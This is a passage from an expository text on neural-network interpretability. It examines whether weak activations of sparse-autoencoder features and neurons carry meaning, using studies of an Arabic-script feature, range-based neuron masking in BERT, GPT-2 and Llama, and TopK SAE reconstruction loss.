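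One of the researchers then rated 412 intervals from features and neurons without knowing which was which. The median interval for a feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which means the rater could not even guess what it responded to. Intervals of stronger activation fitted a feature's description better than weaker ones. Equal intervals give strong activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text, where weak ones are much more common, so a typical activation probably fits its feature's description less well than these scores suggest.

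For a few features, Bricken and colleagues could measure the decline exactly. One responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognize from the characters and which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens.

| Tokens | Share in Arabic script |
|---|---|
| All tokens | 0.13% |
| Feature barely active | 25% |
| Feature active at any level | 81% |
| Feature's activation above 5 | 98% |

These figures also imply a minimum share of weak activations. If Arabic script accounts for at least 25% of activations in every part of the range, as it does at the bottom, then activations of 5 or less make up at least (0.98 − 0.81)/(0.98 − 0.25), or 23%, of the total. If Arabic script accounted for 60% of the activations of 5 or less, those activations would make up 45% of the total.

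Three quarters of the tokens that barely activate the feature are not Arabic, so the label "Arabic script" is usually wrong for them. But Arabic script is still about 190 times as common among those tokens as in the data as a whole, so the weak activations are not pure noise.

Some of the apparent decline in specificity comes from the way researchers measure it. Another feature responds to DNA sequences, and Bricken and colleagues checked it with a program that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The program often found no DNA in text that activated the feature weakly. The researchers then read the examples where the feature was active but the program found no DNA. All but two involved DNA, often with a space or punctuation mark that the program wasn't written to handle.

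Other weak activations may arise because the direction the SAE has found is slightly off. Suppose a feature's direction is tilted 10 degrees from the true direction for Arabic toward an unrelated one for Cyrillic. Arabic text of strength 10 then gives an activation of 10 × cos 10°, or about 9.8, and equally strong Cyrillic text gives 10 × sin 10°, or about 1.7. The top examples would all be Arabic, and Cyrillic would appear only near the bottom. Bricken and colleagues suggest such a tilt as one possible reason why the lower intervals are less consistent. They also trained a second SAE on a model that differed only in its random starting point. Its Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one and was more specific at activations between 0 and 1, so at least some of the weak activations depend on the particular model and SAE.

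Templeton and colleagues found a similar decline in Claude 3 Sonnet, a far larger model. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well activations matched a feature's description. Strong activations received high ratings, while ratings were more mixed for weak activations, which were much more common. The weaker matches were often related to the description. For example, other bridges weakly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A Hebrew feature that Bricken and colleagues studied also responded weakly to other languages with their own scripts.

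Some later work tries to describe more of the activation range. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes guidelines for writing descriptions that remain valid across a broader set of activating contexts. But selecting strong activations is still common. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of SAE on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted a feature as interpretable only if it had at least four contexts with activations above 15, a rule they took from earlier work. GPT-4o then rated samples of features, and the best method averaged 4.44 out of 5. Ratings based on such contexts provide little information about what the features do at weaker activations.

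### Masking one range of a neuron

If a neuron's activation means different things at different strengths, researchers should be able to remove one meaning and leave the others intact. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tried this with BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. The models sorted texts into classes, such as four kinds of news, and the researchers treated each class as a concept.

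For each neuron in the second-to-last layer, they calculated the average activation μ and standard deviation σ over the texts in one class. The range for that class is

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

which contains nearly 99% of the activations if they follow a bell curve, as they roughly did. The researchers then compared two ways of erasing the class. One set the chosen neurons to zero on every text. The other set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the range. They applied both to the half of the neurons most active for the class in BERT and GPT-2, and to 30% in Llama. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two of their datasets.

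| Model and dataset | Erased class: whole neuron | Erased class: range | Other classes: whole neuron | Other classes: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT, encyclopedia topics | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, news | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
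| Llama, encyclopedia topics | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, masking the range erased the target class about as thoroughly as masking whole neurons and did less damage to the other classes. The exception was GPT-2 on the news data, where range masking lowered confidence in the other classes more. Range masking also did less damage to Llama's general use of language. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts text better, rose from 7.0 to between 11.6 and 12.8 with whole-neuron masking, and to about 8 with range masking. In BERT, neither method reduced accuracy on the other news classes, but whole-neuron masking lowered the model's confidence in them more.

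The strength of an activation therefore carries information that a label for the whole neuron leaves out. But masking a range also changes fewer activations than masking the whole neuron, which would reduce the damage even if the ranges had no special meaning. Masking ranges of the same width elsewhere in each neuron's distribution would distinguish between the two explanations.

The ranges are also wide. If two classes' activations follow bell curves with the same σ, a range of 2.5σ on either side of the first class's average contains about 69% of the second class's activations when the averages are 2σ apart, and about 7% when they are 4σ apart. The heavy damage to other classes in Llama suggests that many ranges overlapped a lot.

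A class's range covers nearly all of a neuron's activations on texts of that class, whether they are weak or strong. Haider and colleagues give an example from Llama, neuron 1525, which is mainly associated with science and technology news and whose clearest texts are in the middle of that class's range. Articles near the class average are about microprocessors, while those near the upper limit mix technology with business, and those near the lower limit mix it with world news and sports. A researcher who read only the articles that activated this neuron most would get a less accurate idea of it than one who read those in the middle.

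### Are weak activations noise?

Weak activations often carry information about the input. When an Arabic feature is barely active, the input is much more likely than usual to be Arabic script, and the "example" neuron's activations below 5 come from many prompts that its label does not cover. An informative activation may still have no effect on what the model does, so researchers also have to test its influence.

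Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic feature to zero and checked how the model's predictions changed. The model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, both where the feature had been near the top of its range and, to a lesser extent, where it had been at about half that strength. The feature's effect therefore matched its label well below the maximum, but they did not test tokens where the feature is barely active.

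In a model with one layer, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues therefore argue that the interpretation of large activations matters most. This holds for a single input but not necessarily for a whole dataset, as with the unit that responds to snow and dogs. For the Arabic feature, though, most of the total activation does come from Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues say they have no conclusive argument that larger activations have larger effects in models with many layers.

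Some SAE designs rest on the assumption that weak activations can be discarded. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. Zeng and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with such a reconstruction and measured the effect on the model's predictions. With k = 64 out of 16,384 features, a standard TopK SAE raised next-token cross-entropy by 0.10, so the discarded part of the layer's activations contained something useful.

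Their own SAE chooses, for each token, the layer whose activations matter most for the prediction, and it lowered the cross-entropy by 0.20. To find out why this helped, they split what the SAE had discarded into two parts. One part lay along the direction in which a small change most affects the prediction, and restoring it lowered the cross-entropy by a further 0.11. Restoring the other part raised the cross-entropy by 0.33. The discarded material therefore included both useful information and interference. It also included anything that no feature represented, so the experiment does not measure the effect of weak feature activations alone.

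*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compares SAE features with neurons after keeping only the most active neurons and setting the others to zero. The SAE features were still much more interpretable, so noise from the weakest activations is not the only thing that makes neurons hard to describe.
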